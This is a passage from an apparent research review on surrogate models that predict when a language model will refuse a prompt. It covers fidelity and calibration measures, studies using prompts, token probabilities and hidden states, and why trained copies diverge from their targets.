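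Calibration error measures how closely a surrogate's scores match the target's actual refusal rates. The usual version, expected calibration error, sorts the predictions into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of prompts that the target refused, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. If the target refuses 80 of the 100 prompts that a surrogate scored near 0.8, that bin adds almost nothing to the error. However, a surrogate can have a calibration error of zero without distinguishing between any two prompts. This happens if it gives every prompt a score of 0.10 on a test where the target refuses 10%.

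Calibration matters when someone wants to trust a model's confident predictions and check the others. Gondil asked models to predict their own refusals and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a calibration error of 0.017, and its most confident predictions, about 85% of the total, were right 98.3% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B had a calibration error of 0.216, and its most confident predictions were right 76.3% of the time, slightly less often than its predictions overall.

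Gondil also used two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives a short account of the model behind them. The paper describes an observer who gathers some amount of evidence on each trial and reports a signal when the evidence passes a threshold. The sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the typical evidence with and without a signal, in units of the spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. For a refusal surrogate the signal is a prompt that the target refuses. If H is the share of refusals that the surrogate catches and F is the share of answered prompts on which it raises a false alarm, then

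d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the surrogate is reluctant to predict refusals.

In the earlier example, both surrogates have a d′ of 2.36, but c is 0.65 for the standard-threshold surrogate and 0 for the low-threshold one. They are therefore equally good at separating refused prompts from answered ones. All the differences between them in the table come from their thresholds, and moving a threshold is much easier than training a better surrogate.

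A higher d′ does not always mean more accurate predictions. In Gondil's data, Llama 3.1 405B had a d′ of 3.29 and GPT-5.2 only 2.40, yet GPT-5.2 predicted its own behaviour correctly more often. This is because their criteria differed, at −0.86 for Llama and +0.18 for GPT-5.2. Together with the d′ values, these imply that Llama predicted a refusal for about 99% of the requests it went on to refuse, but also for about 22% of those it went on to answer. For GPT-5.2, the figures were about 85% and 8%.

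The meaning of d′ depends on what a study counts as the signal. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply the same formulas to 13 models, but they treat an unsafe request as the signal and a refusal as a detection. Their d′ therefore measures how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones, not how closely a surrogate matches that model. They found that system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's message, mostly moved the criterion. All 13 models refused more readily under instructions that stressed refusing unsafe requests than under instructions that stressed answering directly, while d′ changed by smaller amounts and less consistently.

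The formulas also assume that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, and that changing the threshold does not change d′. The second assumption holds only roughly for language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested it on a different task, judging whether a text was written by AI. When the researchers raised the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%, the criterion usually moved a lot, but d′ also changed, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. Another problem is that z is infinite at 0 and 1, so a surrogate that catches every refusal in a small test has no finite d′ without a correction, and the choice of correction can affect the result.

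### Agreeing because both are right

Two models can agree on most prompts even if neither has learned from the other, because most developers train their models to refuse requests for help with a bombing and to answer requests for a soup recipe. A surrogate that had learned only this shared policy would match any competent target on both kinds of request.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* how much differences in accuracy can distort a comparison based on agreement. Suppose three independently trained models classify 55%, 75% and 95% of test items correctly. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of the items, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%. By agreement alone, the 75% model looks like the better copy of the 95% model, although neither was trained to copy it.

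Kappa does not correct for agreement that arises because both models are usually right. Suppose half the prompts are harmful and half harmless, and two models each judge 90% of each kind correctly, with independent mistakes. Both are right on 81% of the prompts and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Each refuses half the prompts, so kappa's expected agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. F1 is 0.82 and d′ is 1.83. By these measures, either model would pass for a decent surrogate of the other, although they share mistakes only by chance.

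Goel and colleagues start from a measure called error consistency, which takes its chance level from the two models' accuracies instead of their refusal rates. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the expected agreement is

a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

and the rest of the formula is the same as for kappa. In the example the expected agreement is 82%, exactly what was observed, so error consistency is 0. A positive value would mean that the models make the same mistakes more often than chance allows, which is the kind of similarity one would expect of a copy.

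Goel and colleagues extend this to probabilities with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). For refusals, its observed agreement would be the average of p·s + (1 − p)(1 − s), the chance that the two models match if each decides at random according to its own probability. With only yes-or-no decisions, CAPA gives the same result as error consistency. A surrogate that reproduces the target's probabilities perfectly would still score less than 1 if the target's decisions vary, which matters near the refusal boundary. Its observed agreement would equal the target's self-agreement, which is below 100% for such a target.

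Both measures also need an independent standard of which prompts a model should refuse. The only standard available is a set of labels that somebody chose, and people disagree about many of the prompts that an auditor cares about most. Goel and colleagues did not have this problem because they studied question answering, which has an answer key.

Stanton and colleagues measure fidelity without needing correct answers to compare against. They train a control student by the same procedure, but on the outputs of a different teacher, and then measure how well it agrees with the original teacher. The real student's agreement minus the control's is the part that comes from imitating this particular teacher. In their experiments, mostly on images, the control often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as the real student did.

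The same control would work for refusals. A researcher would send the training prompts to a second chatbot, ideally from another developer, train a second surrogate on its decisions, and test both surrogates on the original target. Suppose the real surrogate agrees with the target on 94% of prompts and the control on 93%. Then the real surrogate could have learned nearly everything it gets right from another developer's model. It may still be good enough for a lightweight filter, but it would be a poor basis for claims about what distinguishes the target from other chatbots. The method roughly doubles the number of queries, and the result depends on which second chatbot is used, since one closely related to the target makes the control hardest to outperform. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If refusals follow the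 same trend, controls will become harder to outperform.

### Agreeing for the same reasons

A surrogate may also match its target's decisions while responding to different parts of the prompt. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured this for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They tested how well each model could stand in for every other, to find out when an openly available model can be used to explain a closed one. They trained no surrogates, and none of their tasks involved refusals.

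The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. For each question, a model's log-odds were recorded as log P(true) − log P(false), which is positive when the model favours "true" and grows with its confidence in that answer. Prediction fidelity is the r² between two models' log-odds. It is 1 if a straight line converts one model's values exactly into the other's, and 0 if the values have no linear relation. Sentences were then deleted from each prompt one at a time to measure how much each deletion changed the log-odds. Attribution fidelity is the r² between two models' changes over 27,516 such deletions. It is high when deleting the same sentences changes both models' log-odds in the same direction.

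Across all 55 pairs, the median prediction fidelity was 0.72 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.45. Individual pairs ranged from 0.10 to 0.96 for predictions and from 0.03 to 0.83 for attributions. The smallest Qwen model was the worst match for every other model. For pairs of one open and one closed model, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.17. Predictions also matched better than attributions on the other three benchmarks.

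The picture changed when they separated the questions by their correct answer.

| BoolQ questions | Median prediction r² | Median attribution r² |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Most models answer most of the questions correctly, so their log-odds form two clusters, one for each answer. Any two competent models will put the same questions in the same cluster, which alone produces a high r². Within a cluster, the models can be compared only on which questions are easier for each model, and they match much less well. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that the overall prediction score mostly measures agreement on the answer. The score is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because model pairs with higher prediction fidelity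 also tended to have higher attribution fidelity (a rank correlation of 0.94).

The attribution scores are fairly reliable. Random variation between runs would limit even the noisiest pair to 0.91, so noise explains little of the gap between 0.45 and 1. To measure how closely two models would match without responding to the sentences' content, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position in the prompt, on questions with the same correct answer and the same pair of model answers. This left an r² of 0.18, nearly all of it from deleting the question itself. For sentences in the passage, shuffling left only 0.02, compared with an observed 0.40.

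If half the prompts in a refusal test are plainly harmful and half are everyday chat, the refusal scores of any two competent models will separate into two clusters and r² will be high. Reporting fidelity separately for harmful and harmless prompts would show whether the surrogate has learned finer distinctions. It would also help to report a threshold-sensitive measure alongside r². If a surrogate's log-odds of refusal are always 3 lower than the target's, r² is 1, but the surrogate predicts an answer for every prompt that the target refuses with a probability between 0.5 and 0.95.

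### Which claims need the same reasons

A company that screens its own traffic needs a surrogate that makes the right decisions on that traffic. Why the surrogate makes them doesn't matter, at least while the traffic stays the same. Someone estimating how often a target refuses needs even less accuracy on individual prompts, because missed refusals and false alarms can cancel out.

Liu and colleagues, who used cheap models to explain expensive ones, first checked that both gave the same prediction. The BoolQ results suggest that matching predictions are not enough to validate an explanation. Even on questions that both models answered correctly, one model's attributions explained only about half the variation in the other's. Chlenski and colleagues recommend testing a surrogate on the kind of claim it is used to support, so an explanation based on deleting sentences calls for a test of attribution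 fidelity.

They also found that a surrogate's explanations are more trustworthy when its answer depends heavily on a single sentence. On the third of questions where this dependence was strongest, Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. Chance would give 29%, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave 63%. The surrogate's confidence in its answer did not indicate when its explanations were more trustworthy. When a closed model answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, the match fell to between 40% and 49%, even on the favourable third. An over-refusal is also a wrong answer, so if the pattern carries over, a surrogate that correctly predicts an answer where the target over-refuses will be little help in explaining the refusal.

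Using a surrogate to predict the effect of changing a prompt also depends on both models answering for the same reasons. Chlenski and colleagues tried ten alternative system prompts on a harder reasoning benchmark. Average prediction fidelity rose from 0.39 to 0.48, but the changes in one model's log-odds poorly predicted the changes in another's (average r² = 0.09).

Similar internals are not enough to show fidelity either, because one model's attention can still be a poor guide to what drives another's answers. In the open models, whose internals the researchers could inspect, attention patterns (how much weight a model gives to each part of the input) were very similar, with a median r² of 0.90 between models. Yet one model's attention barely predicted whether deleting a sentence would raise or lower another model's log-odds, and it explained only about a fifth of the variation in the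 size of the change.

Running the deletion test on refusals would take many queries for a closed model. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models do not give users word probabilities, so an auditor would have to sample replies and count refusals. Deleting each sentence in turn from a ten-sentence prompt gives eleven versions, counting the original, and 20 replies to each makes 220 queries. For a prompt near the refusal boundary, the difference in estimated refusal rate between two versions would have a standard error of about 0.16, so the test would detect only large effects.

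Testing the surrogate on pairs of similar prompts takes less work. The auditor finds pairs in which the target refuses one prompt and answers the other, then counts how often the surrogate's prediction changes in the same direction. Failure on these pairs can have little effect on overall agreement. If a test of 1,000 prompts contains 25 such pairs, a surrogate that gives both prompts in each pair the same prediction misses all 25 changes but gets only 25 prompts wrong, which lowers overall agreement by 2.5 percentage points.

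## How well surrogates have predicted refusals

Only a few studies report how often a predictor matched a target model's refusals. The predictors differ most in the resources they had. Some received only the prompt or a safety verdict on it, some were large language models, and some had access to the target's internal states.

### From the prompt alone

In 2023, Reuter and Schulze published what appears to be the first such study. The table shows how they reduced their eight types of ChatGPT reply to two labels.

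| Type of reply | Number | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | 1,060 | answer |
| Rejects the request | 346 | refusal |
| Answers a related but more acceptable question | 215 | refusal |
| Contradicts an assumption in the prompt | 61 | refusal |
| Disavows the answer it then gives | 21 | refusal |
| Urges the user to consider ethics or safety | 3 | refusal |
| Asks for more information and stops | 12 | left out |
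| Incoherent | 3 | left out |

This left 1,706 labelled replies. Only 346 of the 646 refusals are outright rejections, and a third of the refusals answer a different question. The surrogate therefore had to predict whether ChatGPT would do anything other than simply answer the question it was asked.

A BERT classifier given the replies matched the hand labels 96.5% of the time, compared with 90.6% for logistic regression and 86.7% for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Reuter and Schulze then trained the same three kinds of model as surrogates on the 10,000 Quora questions with machine-made labels. On the 985 hand-labelled questions, BERT's predictions matched ChatGPT's behavior 75.9% of the time, logistic regression's 73.9% and the random forest's 72.2%.

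A surrogate that predicted ChatGPT would answer every question would have done nearly as well. The sample had 400 sincere questions and 600 that Quora had marked as insincere, meaning that they aim to shock or to state an opinion. ChatGPT answered 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones, or about 69% overall. BERT scored seven points higher than that and the random forest three. With 985 questions, the sampling error on each score is almost three points either way.

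ChatGPT answered most of the questions Quora had marked insincere, so knowing which ones were marked would not help a surrogate predict refusals. It answered "Does America really exist?", which was marked insincere, and refused a sincere question about how destructive a bomb made from all the world's uranium would be. If BERT predicted that ChatGPT would answer every sincere question, it must have been right on about 64% of the insincere ones to reach its score. A surrogate that always predicts an answer would be right on 53% of them.

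In the logistic regression, the weights for "Trump", "stupid" and plural names for groups ("girls", "men", "indians", "muslims") pushed the prediction towards refusal. The weight for "what are", which often opens a request for a definition or a list, pushed it towards an answer. Reuter and Schulze could not tell whether ChatGPT avoids controversial figures or whether such figures attract the kind of question it refuses. The distinction hardly matters for predicting refusals of more Quora questions, but it would matter for a polite question about one of these figures.

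Label errors probably explain little of the shortfall. The reply classifier got only 3.5% of its labels wrong, and random errors at that rate barely change the boundary a surrogate learns. People labeled the test replies, although a second reader might have disagreed about which ones count as redirected. ChatGPT's randomness must limit agreement somewhat, but Reuter and Schulze doubted they had reached that limit. Larsen's later work on other models supports them, since the most common label covered about 97% of replies. However, replies to Quora questions about castes or politicians could vary more than replies to Larsen's blunt harmful requests.

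Reuter and Schulze expected to need BERT because it encodes some of what words mean, such as that Joe Biden has more in common with Barack Obama than with Donald Trump. But BERT scored only two points higher than a model whose features were words and short phrases. Either BERT also relied mostly on topic words, or the 10,000 questions, which ranged from Indian regional rivalries to nuclear weapons, included too few close cases for it to learn finer distinctions. Training on different amounts of data would help separate these explanations.

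A much larger test appeared in November 2026. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, was studying whether users leave a chat after a refusal and needed to estimate how likely the model was to refuse each prompt. Kireyev used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The inputs were 1,024 numbers representing the user's first message and a risk score from OpenAI's moderation classifier. Kireyev fitted the trees separately to 19 combinations of a model and a log of real conversations, using only messages with a moderation score above 0.01, which removes most plainly harmless prompts. An AI judge labelled the refusals.

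Kireyev reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a surrogate scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. A surrogate that gives every prompt the same score also gets 0.5, however rare refusals are. The 19 values range from 0.62 to 0.95.

| Target | Conversation log | Prompts | Share refused | AUC |
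|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B, base model | LMSYS | 5,040 | 24% | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat model | LMSYS | 2,365 | 68% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, general | 9,844 | 2% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, extra risky prompts | 20,690 | 14% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, extra risky prompts | 21,400 | 4% | 0.89 |

The base version of Llama, which had no chat or safety training, was the hardest to predict, even though the trees were trained on twice as many prompts for it as for the Llama 2 chat model. Safety training may make refusals depend closely enough on the prompt for a small model to learn the pattern.

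In the two GPT-4.1 mini rows, the surrogate did far better on the log with extra risky prompts. That log contained 2,994 refusals to learn from, compared with 178 in the other. It also came from only 1,017 users, and Kireyev notes that users in these logs often resubmit nearly identical prompts. Each conversation's score came from trees fitted to other conversations, but those conversations could contain copies of the same prompt. Some of the high values may therefore reflect prompts that were already in the trees' training data.

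However, the trees' estimates could be poor even for a request that had copies in the log. One request for a cartoon plot appears ten times in the log for a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times, but the trees gave two of the copies refusal probabilities of only 0.56 and 0.50.

A surrogate with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms when refusals are rare. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused only 884 of its 21,400 prompts. If the scores of refused and answered prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.89 means the curves' centers are 1.73 standard deviations apart. A threshold that catches 70% of the refusals (619) would then raise about 2,300 false alarms, for a precision of 21%.

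### Safety verdicts as predictions

An existing safety classifier could serve as a surrogate without further training, by predicting a refusal whenever it flags a prompt. Kireyev reports how often each model refused the tenth of prompts with the highest moderation scores. Claude Instant refused 85% of them and the Llama 2 chat model 69%. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11%, and two later GPT-4 Turbo versions refused 42% and 26%. These percentages are the precision of predicting a refusal for every prompt in this group, so a flag would be a decent guide to Claude Instant's refusals but a very poor one to those of the March 2023 GPT-4.

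*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) compared refusals with harm labels. Llama 3.2 3B refused only 62.7% of the prompts labelled harmful. It refused 32% of a mixed set of 2,500 harmful and 2,500 harmless prompts, so nearly all its refusals were of harmful prompts. These figures imply that a rule predicting refusal for every harmful prompt and compliance for every harmless one would match the model on about 81% of the mixed set. On the harmful prompts alone, the rule would match the model only 62.7% of the time, because it predicts refusal for all of them.

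A guard model's safety label can differ from the target's refusal because their developers have different policies. The target may also refuse harmless prompts, or answer the safe part of a prompt that a guard model would flag. Some refusals are unrelated to safety. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) gave models instructions such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence attached. The models declined because there was nothing to translate, and a guard model would not be expected to predict such a refusal.

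Guard models identify refusals better when they read the reply. Yang and colleagues used a Llama Guard model to judge replies to harmful instructions, and it correctly classified 84% of the refusals and 88% of the other replies. A safety verdict can serve as a rough refusal label for these replies because a safe reply to a harmful instruction is usually a refusal. The verdict would not work this way for harmless prompts, where most safe replies are answers. Reading the reply also requires querying the target model, which a surrogate is supposed to avoid.

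### A second language model

A capable language model has far more knowledge than BERT and might predict refusals better, but without training for this task it can rely only on its own policy. In *FalseReject*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about two-thirds of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict each other's behaviour, though on tasks that involve no refusals. They tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour.

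The researchers trained a model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, to answer questions about its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the reply would be an even number or what its second character would be. They then trained another model, such as GPT-4o, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Both models had to predict Llama's replies to prompts from datasets left out of the training, without writing out their reasoning first.

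Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, so a difference in general ability does not explain the result. Extra data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

The second model also learned little about how likely each reply was. On one task, the average error in predicted probabilities was 8.7 percentage points for models trained on their own behaviour, 21.3 for models trained on another model's behaviour, and 23.0 for models with neither kind of training. Errors this large would be a serious weakness in a surrogate meant to estimate p(x).

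Binder and colleagues considered several other explanations. If the models had been following simple rules, such as repeating the last item in a list, a second model should have learned them too. Memorised facts would not explain why GPT-4o's predictions about itself changed when its behaviour did. After further training on another model's answers, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by working out its reply internally and then reporting the property it was asked about, which an outside model cannot do.

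This limit may not apply to refusals. The second character of a reply depends on the exact word the model chooses, which another model has little chance of learning, but whether the model refuses is a much coarser property. The closest test in the paper measured how well models could predict a yes-or-no tendency, whether a model would change its answer when the user said "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time, against a baseline of 50%.

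Researchers have not run the same test on refusals. Gondil found that four models predicted their own refusals 80.0% to 95.7% of the time, but did not train a second model to predict those refusals.

### The first word of the reply

With access to the target's word probabilities, one can compute the first-token score from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. It adds up the probabilities of a hand-picked set R of tokens that tend to begin refusals:

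P_R(x) = sum of P(t | x) over all tokens t in R

The paper converts this sum to log-odds, log(P_R / (1 − P_R)), and shows that the log-odds separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) uses the same kind of sum to detect toxic prompts, and so treats the tendency to refuse as a safety label. It notes that the probability of a refusal token can be quite low for a toxic prompt and still be much higher than for a harmless one. It therefore set the threshold at the median score of 200 examples in a small test with "Sorry" as the only refusal token.

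A score like this can rank prompts even when it is far from the true refusal probability. Habibi and colleagues compared the log-probability of the phrase "I can't" with refusals in Llama 3.2 3B's full replies. The AUC was 0.764, so the score ranked prompts only moderately well. When they fitted a simple model to this score, the best cut-off for predicting refusals on harmful prompts was about −28, a probability of less than one in a trillion.

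Kainan and Zychlinski record the probabilities of all possible first tokens, or of the top 20 if the provider reveals no more, so they don't have to pick refusal tokens by hand. They then classify each chat by the three most similar chats in the training data. Across seven models, F1 for the refusal class was between 0.987 and 0.999.

These scores measure how well the classifier recognized messages from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, not how well it predicted refusals. A chat counted as a refusal if its last message came from AdvBench, whatever the model replied. The translation request with no sentence to translate counted as ordinary chat, so correctly predicting that a model would decline it would have counted as an error. The same harmful request could also appear twice, once alone and once after a harmless exchange, which makes it easier for the classifier to find a close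 match.

One small experiment suggests that the first token reflects refusal as well as harm. Kainan and Zychlinski asked three models for a Black Forest cake recipe, with and without a system prompt forbidding it. When the recipe was forbidden, the first-token probabilities moved closer to those for harmful requests.

### Hidden states

Hidden states contain more information than the probabilities of one word. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on the target's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They told the model to refuse malicious requests and sent it malicious and harmless prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset. The probe made a prediction only when its confidence passed a threshold, which they set so that at least 90% of its predictions on separate validation data were correct.

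The probe was confident on 83% of the prompts and right on over 90% of those. If it was right on exactly 90%, its agreement over all prompts would be between 75% and 92%, depending on how it would have done on the rest. When the model had to decline unanswerable questions, the probe was confident on 44% of prompts in one dataset and just over 15% in another. The instruction to refuse may also have made the malicious prompts easier to predict than they would be if the model had relied only on its training.

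*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) reports a broader test, using 5,234 replies to prompts from seven public datasets of jailbreaks, everyday chat and over-refusal. A language model classified 52% of the replies as refusals. A linear probe on the target's last layer, applied after the target had finished its written reasoning, matched these labels on 89.2% of the test prompts.

The probe in Yin and colleagues had a higher average accuracy, above 95%, but on an easier task, where it could have scored that well just by telling harmful requests from everyday chat. The 89.2% figure is better evidence that a probe can predict refusals, because that test included harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

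Habibi and colleagues tried a much simpler surrogate to show which features of a prompt go with refusal. They fitted a linear model to 75 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into features people can often interpret. On harmful prompts, the surrogate matched the target 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for always predicting a refusal. It scored 63.9% on harmful prompts split evenly between refused and answered. On the mixed harmful and harmless set it scored 69.6%, about 11 points below the score calculated above for predicting from the harm label alone.

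A linear model struggles because it gives each feature a single weight. One feature was active both on requests for conspiracy stories and on requests for business email subject lines, so the model could not use it to raise the refusal score for one kind of request and lower it for the other.

These studies do not show how much hidden states add to what can be predicted from the prompt's text alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests this on Qwen3 1.7B, using questions that the model either declined or answered wrongly. A probe on the hidden states did better than a word-frequency classifier on the same data splits, but the probe's score comes from the best of 29 layers, which gives it an advantage. The refusals also seem to concern factual questions rather than harmful requests.

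Noirot Ferrand and colleagues found that classifiers built on the first fifth of some open models matched those models' refusals with an F1 above 0.8, but needed more layers on a different dataset.

### When the decision comes during the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, and the decision to refuse can form during that reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested four open models on 1,946 prompts, generating five chains of reasoning per prompt and five replies per chain. Replies from the same chain varied much less than replies from different chains. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was almost fixed once the reasoning was complete.

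The study also looked at prompts for which different chains led to different decisions, to find where in the chain the outcome was settled. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this often happened in the first sentence. Of two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning, one could lead to a refusal every time and the other to an answer almost every time. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

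A surrogate that reads the target's finished reasoning can reach higher agreement than one that sees only the prompt. Suppose half of the possible chains for a prompt always end in a refusal and the other half always end in an answer. Before the reasoning starts, the refusal probability p(x) is 0.5, so no surrogate can be right more than half the time on that prompt. A surrogate that reads the finished reasoning could be right every time. In general, if p(c) is the refusal probability once chain c is complete, the highest possible agreement goes from max(p(x), 1 − p(x)) to the average of max(p(c), 1 − p(c)) over the chains, which is never lower. But the target has to do its reasoning first, which removes much of the saving from using a surrogate.

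A prediction made partway through the reasoning can also be wrong because the model later changes course. Yin and colleagues applied their probe at each point in the reasoning. In several models that do badly on safety tests, the refusal score rose to about the same level as in safer models and stayed there until it fell sharply in the last few tokens before the reply. Safer models showed little or no drop. In the less safe models, a probe used halfway through would have predicted refusals that didn't happen. Because the probe's training data mixed up refusal with harm, the high scores may partly reflect the model's recognition of a harmful request rather than a settled tendency to refuse it.

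### Comparing the scores

The table includes only studies that report a score for predicting refusals or a proxy for them. A constant guess means always predicting the more common decision.

| Source | Target | Access | Test prompts | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuter and Schulze | ChatGPT, 2023 | Prompt | 985 Quora questions | Agreement | 75.9% (constant guess: about 69%) |
| Kireyev | 15 models, 19 model-and-log combinations | Prompt and moderation score | Real chats, plainly harmless ones removed | AUC | 0.62–0.95 |
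| Kainan and Zychlinski | 7 models | First-token probabilities | About 3,000 chats | F1 against the source of the prompt | 0.987–0.999 |
| Ashok and May | A model told to refuse malicious requests | Hidden state at the end of the prompt | WildJailbreak | Agreement when confident | Over 90%, on 83% of prompts |
| Habibi and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 75 features of the hidden states | Held-out fifth of 5,326 harmful prompts | Agreement | 67.3% (constant guess: 62.6%) |
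| Yin and colleagues | Open reasoning models | Hidden state at the final token | Harmful requests and everyday chat | Accuracy | Over 95% |
| *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* | A reasoning model | Hidden state after reasoning | Held-out part of 5,234 mixed prompts | Agreement | 89.2% (constant guess: about 52%) |

The table is not a ranking, because the studies differ in much more than access. Some of their measures cannot be converted into one another without the underlying counts. Even among the studies that report agreement, a constant guess scores anywhere from 52% to 69%. To adjust for this, one can calculate how much of the gap between the constant guess's score and 100% each surrogate closed. Reuter and Schulze's BERT closed about 22%, the features used by Habibi and colleagues about 13%, and the probe applied after reasoning about 77%.

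That adjustment does not account for how hard the prompts were. Habibi and colleagues' surrogate had to distinguish among harmful prompts, while the probe with the highest adjusted score also classified everyday chat, which is easy. The probe could also use the target's finished reasoning, whereas BERT had only the question. To measure how much each kind of access helps, researchers would need to test all the surrogates on the same target and prompts, with several replies to each prompt.

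## Why training on a model's answers does not produce a copy of it

The prompt-only surrogates tested so far miss many of their targets' refusals. Collecting more answers from the target and training a larger surrogate would produce a faithful copy if three conditions held: the target's answers determine how it treats other prompts, the surrogate is flexible enough to reproduce that behaviour, and training finds the settings that reproduce it. Most of the research that tests these conditions uses image classifiers, so the percentages below don't carry over to refusals, although the causes of failure probably do.

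### Many classifiers fit the same answers

Suppose every training prompt about explosives asks for help with an attack, and the target refuses them all. One surrogate could learn to predict a refusal whenever a prompt mentions explosives, and another could learn to predict one whenever a prompt asks for help with violence. Both fit the training answers perfectly, but they make different predictions for a question about how quarries use dynamite. Adding that one question to the training set would distinguish between them, which even a thousand more prompts about attacks would not do.

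There are 2ⁿ ways to divide n new prompts into refused and answered, or more than a million for 20 prompts. A flexible enough classifier could match all the training answers and any one of these divisions. Neural networks tend to treat similar inputs alike, which makes some divisions more likely than others. But what counts as similar depends on the surrogate, and the target may group prompts differently.

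Jagielski and colleagues prove that some target models can't be copied with any practical number of queries. They construct small two-layer networks whose output is zero except in a tiny region of the input space. If each input feature can take p values, a network with 3k hidden units can limit its non-zero outputs to 1/pᵏ of the space. An attacker who sees only the outputs has to search for that region, which in the worst case takes on the order of pᵏ queries. A pixel in an ordinary image has 256 possible values, so k = 4 means about 4 billion queries.

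Similarly, if a chatbot refused any prompt containing one secret phrase, a surrogate that did not learn the rule would still match the chatbot on almost all ordinary prompts. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee of functional equivalence, but not high fidelity on ordinary traffic.

Jagielski and colleagues also use a theorem about fidelity from Das and colleagues. Under this theorem, the number of examples needed to learn a good copy of a network with random weights grows exponentially with the number of layers. The theorem covers methods that use the data only through noisy averages, including gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Trained networks are far from random, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how many answers a refusal surrogate needs.

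Stanton and colleagues tested whether better data would solve the problem in practice. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The teacher was a group of five networks whose probabilities they averaged, and the student had the same design as one of the five. With the original photographs, flipped and shifted at random, the student agreed with the teacher on 84.5% of test images. Of the many ways they tried to enlarge the training data, blending pairs of photographs worked best, but it raised agreement to only 86%. Adding random noise or unrelated images lowered agreement. Using photographs that the teacher had not trained on helped a little, but agreement peaked at about 85%. They concluded that a shortage of teacher labels was very unlikely to be the main obstacle.

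More answers also cannot help if the student's input lacks the necessary information. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trained students to predict how much a language model's answers to a prompt would vary, given a numerical representation of the prompt. For one model, Qwen3-4B, the students' ranking of trivia questions by predicted variation had almost no correlation with the actual ranking. The paper suggests that the relevant information was not accessible in the representation. A surrogate that estimates p(x) from a short summary of the prompt could fail in the same way.

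### A student as large as its teacher

Small size is not the only reason a surrogate can fail to copy its target. To test whether size was the cause, Stanton and colleagues trained a small network called ResNet-20 to imitate another ResNet-20. The student could have matched its teacher perfectly by having the same weights, but the two agreed on only 77% of test images. When the teacher was a group of networks, doubling the student's depth raised agreement by at most two or three percentage points. A refusal surrogate with a thousandth of its target's parameters may well lack capacity too, but adding capacity would not be enough.

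The students did not even match their teachers on the images they had trained on. The ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes, which is far more training than usual. Using another common training algorithm lowered the agreement.

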